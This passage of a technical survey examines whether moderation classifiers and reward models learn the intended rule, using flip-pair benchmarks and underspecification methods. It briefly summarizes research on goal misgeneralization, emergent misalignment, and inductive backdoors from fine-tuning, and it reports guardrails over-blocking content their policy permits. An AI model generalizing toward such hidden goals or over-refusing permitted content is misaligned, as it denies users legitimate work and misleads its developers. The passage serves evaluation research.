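3. At the same time, train the heads to give unrelated answers on unlabeled data from the new setting.
4. Find the unlabeled items on which the heads differ most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

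In the second and third steps, training minimizes

Σ L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_rate(f_i).

The first term measures each head's errors on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between the answers of two heads, f_i and f_j, on the unlabeled data, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third keeps the share of items each head assigns to a category near a preset rate, which stops a head from differing from the others by labeling every item a cow. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

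Lee and colleagues reward heads for giving independent answers rather than simply for disagreeing, because a head that reversed every answer of another would still be using the same features. If one head relies on the animal and another on the background, and the new images mix animals and backgrounds evenly, knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's.

The researchers tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate. When the researchers trained two networks separately and chose the better one in the same way, the figure was 36.0%. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

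The method works less well when the candidate rules rarely disagree. Rule A would block 35% of the platform's messages next month, and Rule B would block 40%. If their answers were independent, the rules would disagree on 47% of messages (0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.40), but they disagree on only 5%. Training the heads towards independence would therefore push them away from both rules.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured this weakness in DivDis and a similar method. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabeled data had a different mix from the one that suited the method, and by up to 20 points when they used the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best. Using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. This matters because the last step can only choose among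 the rules the heads have learned, so extra labels will not help if no head has learned the intended rule.

### Concept extrapolation and HappyFaces

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, have worked on the same problem under the name concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) states the task formally. The program receives labeled data on which all the candidate concepts agree and unlabeled data on which they sometimes differ. The labels cannot identify the desired concept, so the program first has to learn a separate classifier for each candidate.

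With their method, ACE, the developer sets a minimum for the mix rate, which is the share of new items on which the candidates disagree. ACE then trains the heads to disagree confidently on that minimum share of items, choosing those where they already disagree most. With a minimum of 5%, it would train them to disagree on 50 of the platform's 1,000 messages. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10%, while DivDis had its best results at 50%. ACE did poorly when the minimum was set above the true rate, so the developer still needs to guess that rate reasonably well.

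Aligned AI's HappyFaces test is a simple example of the problem. Each image shows a face with a word printed across it. In the labeled images, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every other face the word "SAD". The unlabeled images contain all four combinations. The program has to produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, and the testers score both on equal numbers of each combination. If both classifiers detect only the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, so a program can average 75% without separating expression from word. The company's method reached 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabeled images had a mismatched face and word.

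A person then has to say whether a smiling face marked "SAD" is happy. The right answer depends on whether the developer wanted to detect emotions or read text. HappyFaces makes this task easier than it would be on a platform. Its designers put exactly two competing features into the images and asked for two classifiers, whereas a moderation team would not know how many rules fit its labels.

Armstrong and colleagues also applied ACE to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, about six percentage points more than the 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without a person's choice.

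### Whether pretrained models already have the right category

Many of these experiments used models that had learned little about the world beforehand. A modern language model has already learned the usual meaning of "harassment", so a few labels may be enough to identify that category. One early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence. On that view, the 2^(N − n) remaining divisions are not a serious problem, because nearly all of them are arbitrary collections of images that no capable learner would consider.

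Some evidence supports this. D'Amour and colleagues also tested larger image models pretrained on 300 million pictures. Pairs of these models disagreed on 25% of the photographs with unusual settings, half the rate for the ResNet-50s. Part of the difference must come from the larger models' higher accuracy, since two models that are both right cannot disagree. Daniels and colleagues report that the rules ACE learned corresponded to meaningful human concepts, although they chose datasets with two clear concepts.

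Context can also change what a fine-tuned language model learns from the same kind of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated tasks too. This did not happen when the training data gave a harmless reason for the code, such as a computer security class. The models must have used some distinction between harmful and legitimate purposes, which the code alone does not provide.

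But more than one human-like category can fit the same training data. "Insult" and "unwanted contact" are both familiar ideas, as are a smile and the word "HAPPY". In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned models on a tiny set of bird names used in the 19th century but not today. The models then behaved more broadly as if they were living in the 19th century. Any person would recognize that category of behavior, and it fits the training data, but a developer who wanted old bird names would not have intended it.

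The effect also occurs with material that a company might use. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. Its answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its general abilities remained intact. They found similar shifts after training on workplace policies. A platform that trains a language model on its moderators' decisions about one topic should therefore check the model's verdicts on other topics.

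Pretraining appears to rule out most of the alternatives in Yudkowsky's count. This also makes testing easier, because people can more readily name the remaining rules and write messages that distinguish between them. The evidence does not show that a pretrained model will learn the intended rule.

Knowing a category is also different from applying it. Rob Bensinger made a related point in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a reply to comments on Yudkowsky's essay. A language model might correctly explain why friendly messages can be harassment, yet allow them after fine-tuning on examples of harassment that all contained insults. To find out what the classifier will block, a tester has to look at its verdicts rather than rely on its explanation of the category.

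### What behavior cannot settle

Some candidate rules are hard to separate because the tester may not know the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even labels that are always correct leave open whether a model learns to give the correct label or the one a person would give. For example, if a sender forges a conversation so that the recipient appears to welcome the messages, the rules "harassment" and "what a moderator would call harassment" give different verdicts, but a moderator who believes the forgery will mark the wrong one as correct. Testers who make the forgery themselves know the right answer, but they can only do this for kinds of deception they have thought of.

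Even with perfect labels, a model's behavior on a finite test is consistent with every rule that gives the same verdicts on the test items. Which rule the model uses matters to the platform only if the rules give different verdicts on some possible message, and they may do so on messages the platform hasn't seen. Examining a model's internal workings might help predict those verdicts, as the critic's values in CoinRun revealed a preference for the wall. However, Daniels and colleagues judge current methods of this kind far from reliable at describing how a model will behave outside its training data.

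## Do harm classifiers change their verdicts when the rule changes?

Flip pairs let testers check whether a harm classifier uses its content policy, without having to look inside the model. In several 2026 tests that used flip pairs or similar rule changes, the policy affected most models' verdicts much less than it should have.

### How PolicyShiftBench builds flip pairs

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, has 2,000 test instances based on 265 images. Each instance combines an image with seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The model should block the image if any of the seven forbids it. The benchmark has 28 policies in all, written for settings such as social media, schools and news archives. Each image appears with 7.55 sets of policies on average, and for 262 of the 265 images, the correct verdict depends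 on which set is used.

For example, a privacy policy for sharing photos on social media allows clear faces and license plates, while one for street-view maps forbids both. A photo of a woman beside her car follows the first policy but violates the second.

A program computed the labels. Three AI models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a legible license plate, and the researchers kept the majority answer. All three agreed 97.5% of the time. The program then applied each policy to those answers. The street-view policy becomes

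block if there is a clear face OR a license plate OR an identity or bank card OR a phone number or address.

The recorded facts about each image stay the same, so a label changes only when the policy changes. Those facts can be wrong. Human reviewers judged 95% of the labels they checked to be reasonable, and people who did the task without seeing the labels were right 88% to 90% of the time.

The Policy Shift Score measures how many flip pairs a model passes. The researchers group instances that share an image and a target category, then form every pair within the group whose correct verdicts differ. If group g has F_g such pairs and the model gets both verdicts right in c_g of them, the score over G groups is

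(1/G) Σ c_g / F_g.

Suppose a model judges a picture of a toy gun under three violence policies, and only the policy for schools forbids the picture. The school policy forms a flip pair with each of the other two. If the model blocks the picture under the school policy and one of the others, it passes one of the two pairs, so the group scores 50%.

Song and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a correct block must also name the violated category. They require it in their comparison with other benchmarks and in their sample cases, but the formula in their appendix uses only the verdict. The results suggest that only the verdict counts, at least for accuracy and F1. In one half of the benchmark, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocked nearly everything, and its scores imply about 483 correct blocks out of a possible 500. It is very unlikely to have named the right category in almost every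 case.

### Why a high F1 can hide a failure to use the policy

Half of the instances call for a block. A classifier that blocks everything therefore has 50% precision and 100% recall, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%.

A classifier that blocks everything passes no flip pairs, because each pair has a side it should allow. A classifier that blocks at random with probability *q* gets the forbidding side right with probability *q* and the permitting side right with probability 1 − *q*, so it passes *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs. That is 9% if it blocks nine times in ten, and 25% at most.

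Accuracy can also mislead, because some categories contain mostly violations and others hardly any. The benchmark has two halves of 1,000 instances, and in one of them most nudity instances call for a block while almost all instances about brands or text in images do not. On that half, Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocks nearly everything and another small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, allows nearly everything. Using the first model's verdicts for nudity and privacy and the second's for the other five categories would give about 77% accuracy, while no model without special training exceeded 71.3%. Yet this combination would pass almost no flip pairs, because both sides of a pair concern the same category and would nearly always get the same verdict.

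### How the models scored

The table averages the two halves. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and F1 that Song and colleagues report.

| Classifier | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Forbidden items blocked | Permitted items allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 66.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% | 71% | 34% |
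| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% | 30% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 44% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 62% | 87% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 76% | 81% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized guardrail that writes out its reasoning, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but passes hardly any pairs. It blocked 71% of the images the policy forbade and 66% of those the policy allowed, so the policy made very little difference to its verdicts.

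Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite tendency and allowed most images under either kind of policy. Its score is lower than a coin's, but a coin would not be a better moderator, because it also gets a quarter of the pairs exactly backwards. On flip pairs,

accuracy = 50% + (share passed − share backwards) / 2.

A model that usually repeats its verdict when the rule changes can be more accurate than random guessing while passing fewer pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 57.3% of instances.

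GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly used the policies, and most of their errors were failures to block. GPT-5.4's score can exceed the share of forbidden items it blocked because the score gives every group equal weight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published these models' scores on this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect results with redefined constants suggest that newer models would do better, although checking a picture against seven policies is a harder task.

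Song and colleagues did not calculate a Policy Shift Score for people. People averaged 89% accuracy, which would correspond to passing 78% of flip pairs if every error fell in a different pair, and up to 89% if the errors fell in the same pairs. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which the researchers trained for this task, scores below that range.

### Training on both sides of a boundary

PolicyShiftGuard-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that passed 4.8% of the pairs. In the first stage of training, it learned from 3,000 labeled instances. The researchers varied the order and names of the policies so that it could not rely on either. The second stage used 1,908 matched pairs, each with one image, a policy that forbids it and a policy that permits it. The idea resembles the contradictory labels behind CoPE, but the loss also includes a term that compares the two sides of a pair:

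L_pair = max(0, m − [s(block | forbidding policy) − s(block | permitting policy)]).

Here s is the model's score for blocking, and m is the desired margin between the two scores. With a margin of 1 and scores of 3.0 and 2.6, this term of the loss is 0.6. If the model ignores the policy, the scores are equal and the term is m, however harmful the image looks. The other terms train the model to give the right verdict on each side, the right category and the exact form of the answer.

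The second stage trained the 7B model further on cases near the boundary. With the comparison, this raised its average F1 from 72.9% after the first stage to 76.9%. Without the comparison, F1 fell to 59.2%.

The effect on flip pairs was more mixed. Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies from the first stage of training, and the other half uses 12 held-out policies. During the second stage, the 7B model's Policy Shift Score fell from 83.1% to 73.8% on the first-stage policies and rose from 57.5% to 70.4% on the held-out ones. The 3B model's score on the held-out policies did not improve, going from 52.2% to 50.5%.

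Some of the 7B model's gain also made up for a loss in the first stage. Varying the order and names of the policies had lowered its held-out score by 9.7 points, so a model trained without that variation would have scored about 67.2%. The complete method scored only about three points higher. Song and colleagues repeated their evaluations but do not report repeating the training, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

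PolicyShiftGuard-7B did especially badly on one held-out policy. The privacy policies in its training data list things to block, such as bank cards. The held-out policy, for a bank's identity check, blocks every image *except* those showing an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on 15.3% of these instances, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model had apparently learned that privacy policies forbid certain objects, and it did not adjust when a policy required one. This failure barely affects its Policy Shift Score, because all or nearly all of these instances should be blocked and so have no partner with the opposite answer.

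### Deleting or reordering rules

PolicyShiftBench replaces one policy with another, which can change several clauses at once. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) makes a smaller change. It takes text conversations that break a rule on an operator's list and deletes only that rule, so the correct verdict changes from unsafe to safe.

Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although Hoover and colleagues had trained the DynaGuard models on 40,000 varied policies. With the full list, DynaGuard-8B had the best F1 of the three.

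This supports the suspicion that a model can do well on DynaBench by spotting unusual behavior, which looks the same after the rule against it is removed. But DynaGuard does not ignore its rules entirely. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, all three models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard evidently responds more to the presence of rules than to their content.

The exact percentages are less certain. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether they count conversations that a model had called safe from the start. If they do, a model that rarely flags anything could score well without changing its verdicts, and one that always answers "safe" would score 100%. A better measure would count a case as passed only if the model flagged the conversation under the full list and cleared it under the shorter one. DynaGuard's low figure could also result partly from a flaw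 in the benchmark, if some conversations broke a second rule that nobody had recorded.

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, changed order | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
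| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points, while GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4. Either change means that the position of a rule affected the outcome. A model that ignores the rules would never change its verdict when they change, so high consistency alone doesn't show that a model uses them. A test needs both a change that should alter the verdict and one that should not.

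Li and colleagues trained their guardrail, LPG, with a newly sampled and shuffled list of rules for each example. They tested several models on an altered version of DynaBench, in which they shuffled half the lists and deleted from 30% of the unsafe examples the rules those examples broke. LPG's accuracy was 73.9% on the original test and 72.2% on the altered one, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. But DynaGuard-8B reached 71.8% on the altered test, so training on varied lists gave LPG almost no advantage over the larger DynaGuard model.

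### Policies that conflict with common sense

SafeEditBench, the test set in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, includes more extreme policies. The researchers took harmful images and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labeled all the images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image, while 59% of the images violate the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. Such extreme policies clearly show whether a model follows the policy it is given, though whether it should follow them is a separate question.

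Qwen2.5-VL-7B still blocked 53% of the images under the policy that allows them all. That policy does mention limits on incitement to violence and targeted harassment, so some of these blocks may have been defensible readings of the text. Under the strictest policy the model's F1 was 70.3%, which looks much better. But a classifier that blocked everything would score

2 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) = 74%.

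The researchers also trained the model on labels from a single policy and tested it on all five. Under the most permissive policy, "allow" was the right answer to every training example, so fine-tuning on it predictably produced a classifier that allowed everything. It had 100% accuracy under that policy and an F1 of zero under the other four. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy to 84.4%. Scores fell by 6.8 and 1.4 points under the two most permissive policies and rose slightly under the other two. The researchers call the losses severe, but they were small.

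Reinforcement learning on the most permissive policy did much less damage elsewhere, which the researchers take as a sign that it reduces overfitting. But accuracy under the training policy rose only from 47.5% to 50%, so the model may have kept its other abilities because it had hardly changed.

Training with a policy in the prompt does not by itself make a model use the policy. SafeGuard-VL-RL, the guardrail produced by the paper's main method, was trained this way with reinforcement learning. It averaged 45.6% across the five policies, below the 48.7% of the model it started from. Adding edited images to the training data raised the average to 49.4%. SafeGuard-VL-RL also did worse than its starting model on PolicyShiftBench, passing 4.0% of flip pairs compared with 4.8%.

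### How much the rule changes the chance of a block

The dynamic-rule test in *SingGuard* can be used to compare how much a verdict depends on the active rule and how much on what the model usually treats as harmful. Its 2,000 examples are split equally into four groups by whether the content is harmful under SingGuard's default categories and whether an active rule forbids it. When no rule forbids the content in a group, any block is an error, so the blocking rate can be calculated from the reported accuracy. SingGuard's figures are for the version that reasons before its final answer.

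| Content under the default categories | Does an active rule forbid it? | Blocked by Qwen3-VL-8B | Blocked by SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Harmful | No | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Harmless | Yes | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless | No | 5.6% | 8.4% |

A rule that forbids the content raises SingGuard's blocking rate by 48 or 49 points, whether the content is normally harmful or harmless. Such a rule raises the blocking rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model SingGuard was built on, by 26 points for harmful content and 32 for harmless content. SingGuard's training therefore made the rule affect its verdicts considerably more.

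The default categories still influence SingGuard's verdicts. When the rules treat both kinds of content the same way, it blocks normally harmful content about 19 percentage points more often than normally harmless content. A platform that bans something most people consider harmless could expect SingGuard to miss more than two fifths of the violations. If a platform lifts a ban, SingGuard would do no better than the general model, since both still block over a quarter of the newly allowed content.

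The four groups contain different examples, so these are average effects, not results for flip pairs. SingGuard's training data come closer to flip pairs because they combine the same content with edited rules. The developers discard examples whose new label does not match the edited rule.

### Does written reasoning help?

The studies appear to disagree on whether reasoning helps classifiers follow changed rules. Li and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3-4B respond more often to a deleted rule and less often to a change in order. SingGuard was 74.2% accurate on the dynamic-rule test when it reasoned and 72.0% when it answered immediately. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less effective for following policies, because their 7B model had an average F1 of 64.6% after both stages of training with reasoning and 76.9% without it.

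Much of the conflict comes from comparing different things. In Song and colleagues' own results, reasoning helped models without special training. It raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6% to 29.8%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4% to 17.8%. The smaller model's figures need caution because its reported accuracy and F1 would require about 534 correct "allow" decisions, while that half of the benchmark has only 500 instances that should be allowed. Perhaps the researchers left out some unreadable answers.

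In the second stage of PolicyShiftGuard's training, the version with reasoning used reinforcement learning, while the version without reasoning used the loss that compares both sides of a pair. The first stage is a fairer comparison because both versions learned from the same instances. Reasoning still lowered the 7B model's F1 in that stage, from 72.9% to 64.0%.

One possible reason is that the explanations in the training data came from a model that already had the correct answer, so the student may have learned to write plausible explanations without learning to find the answer. But Li and colleagues' training explanations also came from a model that had been given the answers, and reasoning still helped. On the altered DynaBench, the same small model reached 68.1% without reasoning and 73.1% with it. DynaBench gives about 14 rules per example and sometimes as many as 91, so reasoning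 may help a model find the one that applies. PolicyShiftBench always gives seven policies, and much of its difficulty is in seeing small details of an image. None of these experiments varies only the number of rules, so this explanation remains a guess.

Whether a classifier gives its verdict before or after reasoning may also matter. SingGuard gives a first verdict before it reasons, and its developers found that the reasoning could justify that verdict instead of checking it. They therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement learning update but still rewarded the final answer.

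Reasoning also makes classifiers slower. SingGuard takes 7.28 seconds per example with full reasoning and 0.43 seconds without it. A hybrid version, which reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain, averages 0.67 seconds and has nearly the same accuracy as full reasoning, 73.8%. LPG replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text. It was 72.2% accurate on the altered DynaBench, within a point of the version that wrote out its reasoning.

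### Following a rule and understanding harm

One possible objection is that all these tests measure how well a model follows instructions, which is different from understanding harm. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to DynaBench, whose rules include "Never use emojis." A model can enforce that rule perfectly even if it can't recognize a threat.

One test uses safety rules, with 1,000 conversations and three versions of the policy for each. In the first version, the model can judge each rule separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel another or make it stricter. The third expresses the rules in invented terms that a model cannot have learned beforehand. The model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, did so in 54.0% of cases with the first version, 35.3% with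 the second and 12.9% with the third.

As with OpenAI's multi-policy accuracy, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The policies contain about 21 rules on average. If the lists are equally long in all three versions and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 was right about 97%, 95% and 91% of the time on individual rules. The invented terms still made a large difference. They probably kept the model from using its existing knowledge of harm, but they also made the rules harder to read, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

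An operator who uses a classifier to enforce a policy largely wants it to follow the rule, but a model can't apply an exemption for news photographs unless it can recognize a news photograph. A model that never flags real violence will also fail, however carefully it reads the policy, so a flip pair must include a case that the model should block. The objection is stronger when a policy leaves something open to judgment. Song and colleagues could compute their labels only because each of their policies reduces to a list of observable facts. No such list would settle whether "the blue door, the broken gate" is a threat, and a model could pass every pair in PolicyShiftBench without being able to judge such a message.

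Tests based on a platform's actual decisions would include more of these cases. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), earlier moderation benchmarks had neither human labels under a particular platform's policies nor the platform's own decisions for comparison. The RedNotes study comes close to such a test. Testers could give a model each of the study's relabeled posts with the old policy and then with the new one, which could supply flip pairs from a real policy change.

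## Do reward models change their rankings when the criterion changes?

A flip pair for a reward model keeps the prompt and two responses the same but reverses the criterion, for example from thoroughness to brevity. Most reward models would fail every such pair because they don't receive the criterion as input. Some newer models do, and it affects their rankings. But a model can score well on the main benchmarks even if the criterion has little effect on its rankings, and in a more direct test, a small judge model rarely changed its verdict when the criterion was reversed.

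### Why an ordinary reward model cannot follow a new criterion

The usual training loss for a pair of responses comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses a and b, the model assumes that

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

The formula has no term for the criterion, so a reward model that prefers the thorough answer will still prefer it after the developer decides to reward brevity. The model gets one side of each flip pair right and the other wrong, so its equivalent of the Policy Shift Score is zero.

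A developer can write the criterion into the prompt x, since x is only text. But as with written definitions, the model may learn to ignore the criterion unless training varied it in ways that changed the correct ranking. Testers can still test an ordinary reward model on new kinds of comparisons under the old standard, or retrain it on new preferences and see how well it adapts.

### GENIES and the persona problem

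*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of reward models on new kinds of comparison. It uses 69 pairs of datasets, one for training and one for testing. The task is always to choose the response that better follows an instruction, so the criterion stays fixed, as it does in BREEDS. In six of the eight categories of pairs, the test data differ greatly from the training data, for example in subject, difficulty or language. The other two categories test whether a model has learned particular wrong rules. The 15 hardest pairs form a benchmark called GENIES.

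The researchers' main model, LLaMA-30B, handled most of the large differences well. After training on Python problems, it chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones.

Reward models did much worse on the tests for wrong rules. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. In tests like this, models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. They also favored responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models scored how closely a response matched a persona familiar from internet text, such as someone who would want the $100, rather than whether it followed the instruction. As with goal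 misgeneralization in CoinRun, the models' skills carried over to the new setting but the intended objective did not.

One of these tests nearly reverses the criterion. The instruction is to give a wrong answer, so the false response should rank above the true one. The models had this instruction in their input and still favored accurate answers.

Clymer and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B, trained as a reward model, agreed with a simple rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct answers on only 66%. The rule picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. The reward model's errors matched the rule's only slightly more closely when the rule worked better on the training data (a correlation of 0.2). This gives little support to the idea that the model learned the rule because the better responses in its training data were usually more predictable. The researchers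 suggest that models may rely more on features that are common in their pretraining data, although they consider the evidence for this weak.

Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects and harder problems, but on average they did no better on the tests for wrong rules. The best training method on GENIES, which used the model's internal representations, was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. These models are several years old, and current ones may do better. But the results show that a model can perform well on unfamiliar subjects and still have learned a wrong rule.

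### RewardAnything and RABench

More recent reward models take the criterion c as an input, so the score becomes r(x, a, c) and the ranking can change with c. In *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a criterion, a prompt and a list of responses, then writes its reasoning and ranks the responses. The researchers wrote 200 criteria, such as favoring an encouraging tone or clear language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

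They built RABench as follows:

1. They combined the 50 criteria with prompts from an existing test of reward models.
2. Ten language models wrote responses to each combination, and each model had instructions to follow the criterion.
3. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, independently scored and ranked the responses.
4. An algorithm kept the longest ranking in which enough of the judges, for example three out of four, supported every pairwise preference.
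5. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept it only if both considered it valid.

This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses.

| Model | Correct pairs on RABench |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B, an ordinary reward model | 63.0% |
| FsfairX-8B, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything started from | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything-8B, trained and tested without criteria | 67.4% |
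| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The most informative comparison is with the version that was given no criteria, which was still right about 67.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. More than half of RewardAnything's advantage over guessing therefore required no criterion. One likely reason is that all ten writers were trying to follow the criterion, so the more capable ones tended to write the better responses. Many criteria, such as coherent reasoning or a clear structure, also describe almost any good answer.

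Reading the criterion still added 14.5 points on a test whose criteria were new to the model. Some of that gain may reflect the four judges' preferences, since RewardAnything's training data came from judgments produced in much the same way. GPT-4.1 had a more direct advantage because it helped determine the correct answers for the test Yu and colleagues then gave it.

RABench has no flip pairs like those used for harm classifiers. The writers produced new responses for each criterion, so a model never has to rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

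Yu and colleagues also tried adding a criterion to the prompts of ordinary reward models. They used RM-Bench, whose hardest comparisons pair a short, correct answer with a wrong one that has more detail and formatting, and told every model to put accuracy before style. On these comparisons, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the correct answer only 52.6% of the time. RewardAnything reached 84.4%, or 81.5% in a later evaluation by another group. Adding the criterion to the prompt evidently did not make the ordinary model follow it.

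### PrincipleBench

That later evaluation comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, who trained a reward model to judge whether a single response satisfies a given criterion. Its score is

r(x, a, c) = log P(yes | x, a, c) − log P(no | x, a, c).

The score is about 2.2 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and about 0.4 if it gives 60%. The training data cover 1,414 criteria, which a language model extracted from people's written feedback.

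To test the model, the researchers created PrincipleBench from human judgments on seven criteria, including accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. All three annotators agreed that one response in each of its 487 pairs meets the criterion and the other does not. The human labels are an improvement on RABench, but a model can score almost as well without reading the criterion. The criterion-reading model judged 91.6% of pairs correctly, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't read the criterion, judged 89.5% correctly, a difference of roughly ten pairs.

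This is because nobody normally wants an answer to be inaccurate, irrelevant or repetitive, so a model that picks the better answer overall will usually be right on these criteria. The criterion matters only when the better answer overall is worse on that criterion. This may have happened more often with repetition, where the criterion-reading model got every pair right and the ordinary one got 89.7% right.

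Another experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the criterion. Wang and colleagues took two other benchmarks, in which each part has its own criterion, and replaced every criterion with "accuracy of information". The model's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench. Since nothing else changed, the model must have been using the original criteria to some extent.

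Reward benchmarks may also contain clues unrelated to quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the shorter response was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A model that scores shorter answers higher would have an advantage there, whatever criterion it was given.

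### What happens when the criterion is reversed

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) changed the criterion and kept the response the same. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with criteria written by clinicians, and used one response to each from Gemma and one from Llama, both small language models. Another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether the response satisfied the original criterion and whether it satisfied the reversed one. It judged responses individually instead of ranking them, but developers can use such verdicts as rewards.

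The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. It answered "violated" both times in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's.

These flip rates are close to what unrelated verdicts would produce. Across both versions of the criterion, the judge answered "violated" about 91% of the time for Gemma's responses. Two independent verdicts with that probability would differ in

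2 × 0.908 × 0.092 ≈ 16.7%

of cases. The same calculation for Llama gives about 31%. The flips are therefore no evidence that the judge understood the reversal, since a weighted coin would have produced nearly as many.

Some of the repeated verdicts may have been correct, however. Suppose a criterion requires a response to recommend a drug at the right dose, and the reversed version requires the wrong dose. A response that mentions no drug fails both, so its correct verdict stays the same. The correct verdict is certain to flip only if a response cannot fail both criteria. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but checking that the meanings are opposite would not necessarily catch this problem.

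A second experiment kept the criterion the same and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy each criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both backwards in 17.8%. Random guessing would give 25% for each, so the judge could detect some of the differences. The experiment with reversed criteria counted a change in either direction as a success, so its figures are not directly comparable with these. Counted that way, the judge changed its verdict in 55.6% of the response pairs.

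The experiment covers one small judge and one medical dataset, and another small model wrote the reversals. It therefore provides little evidence about how a leading model would perform.

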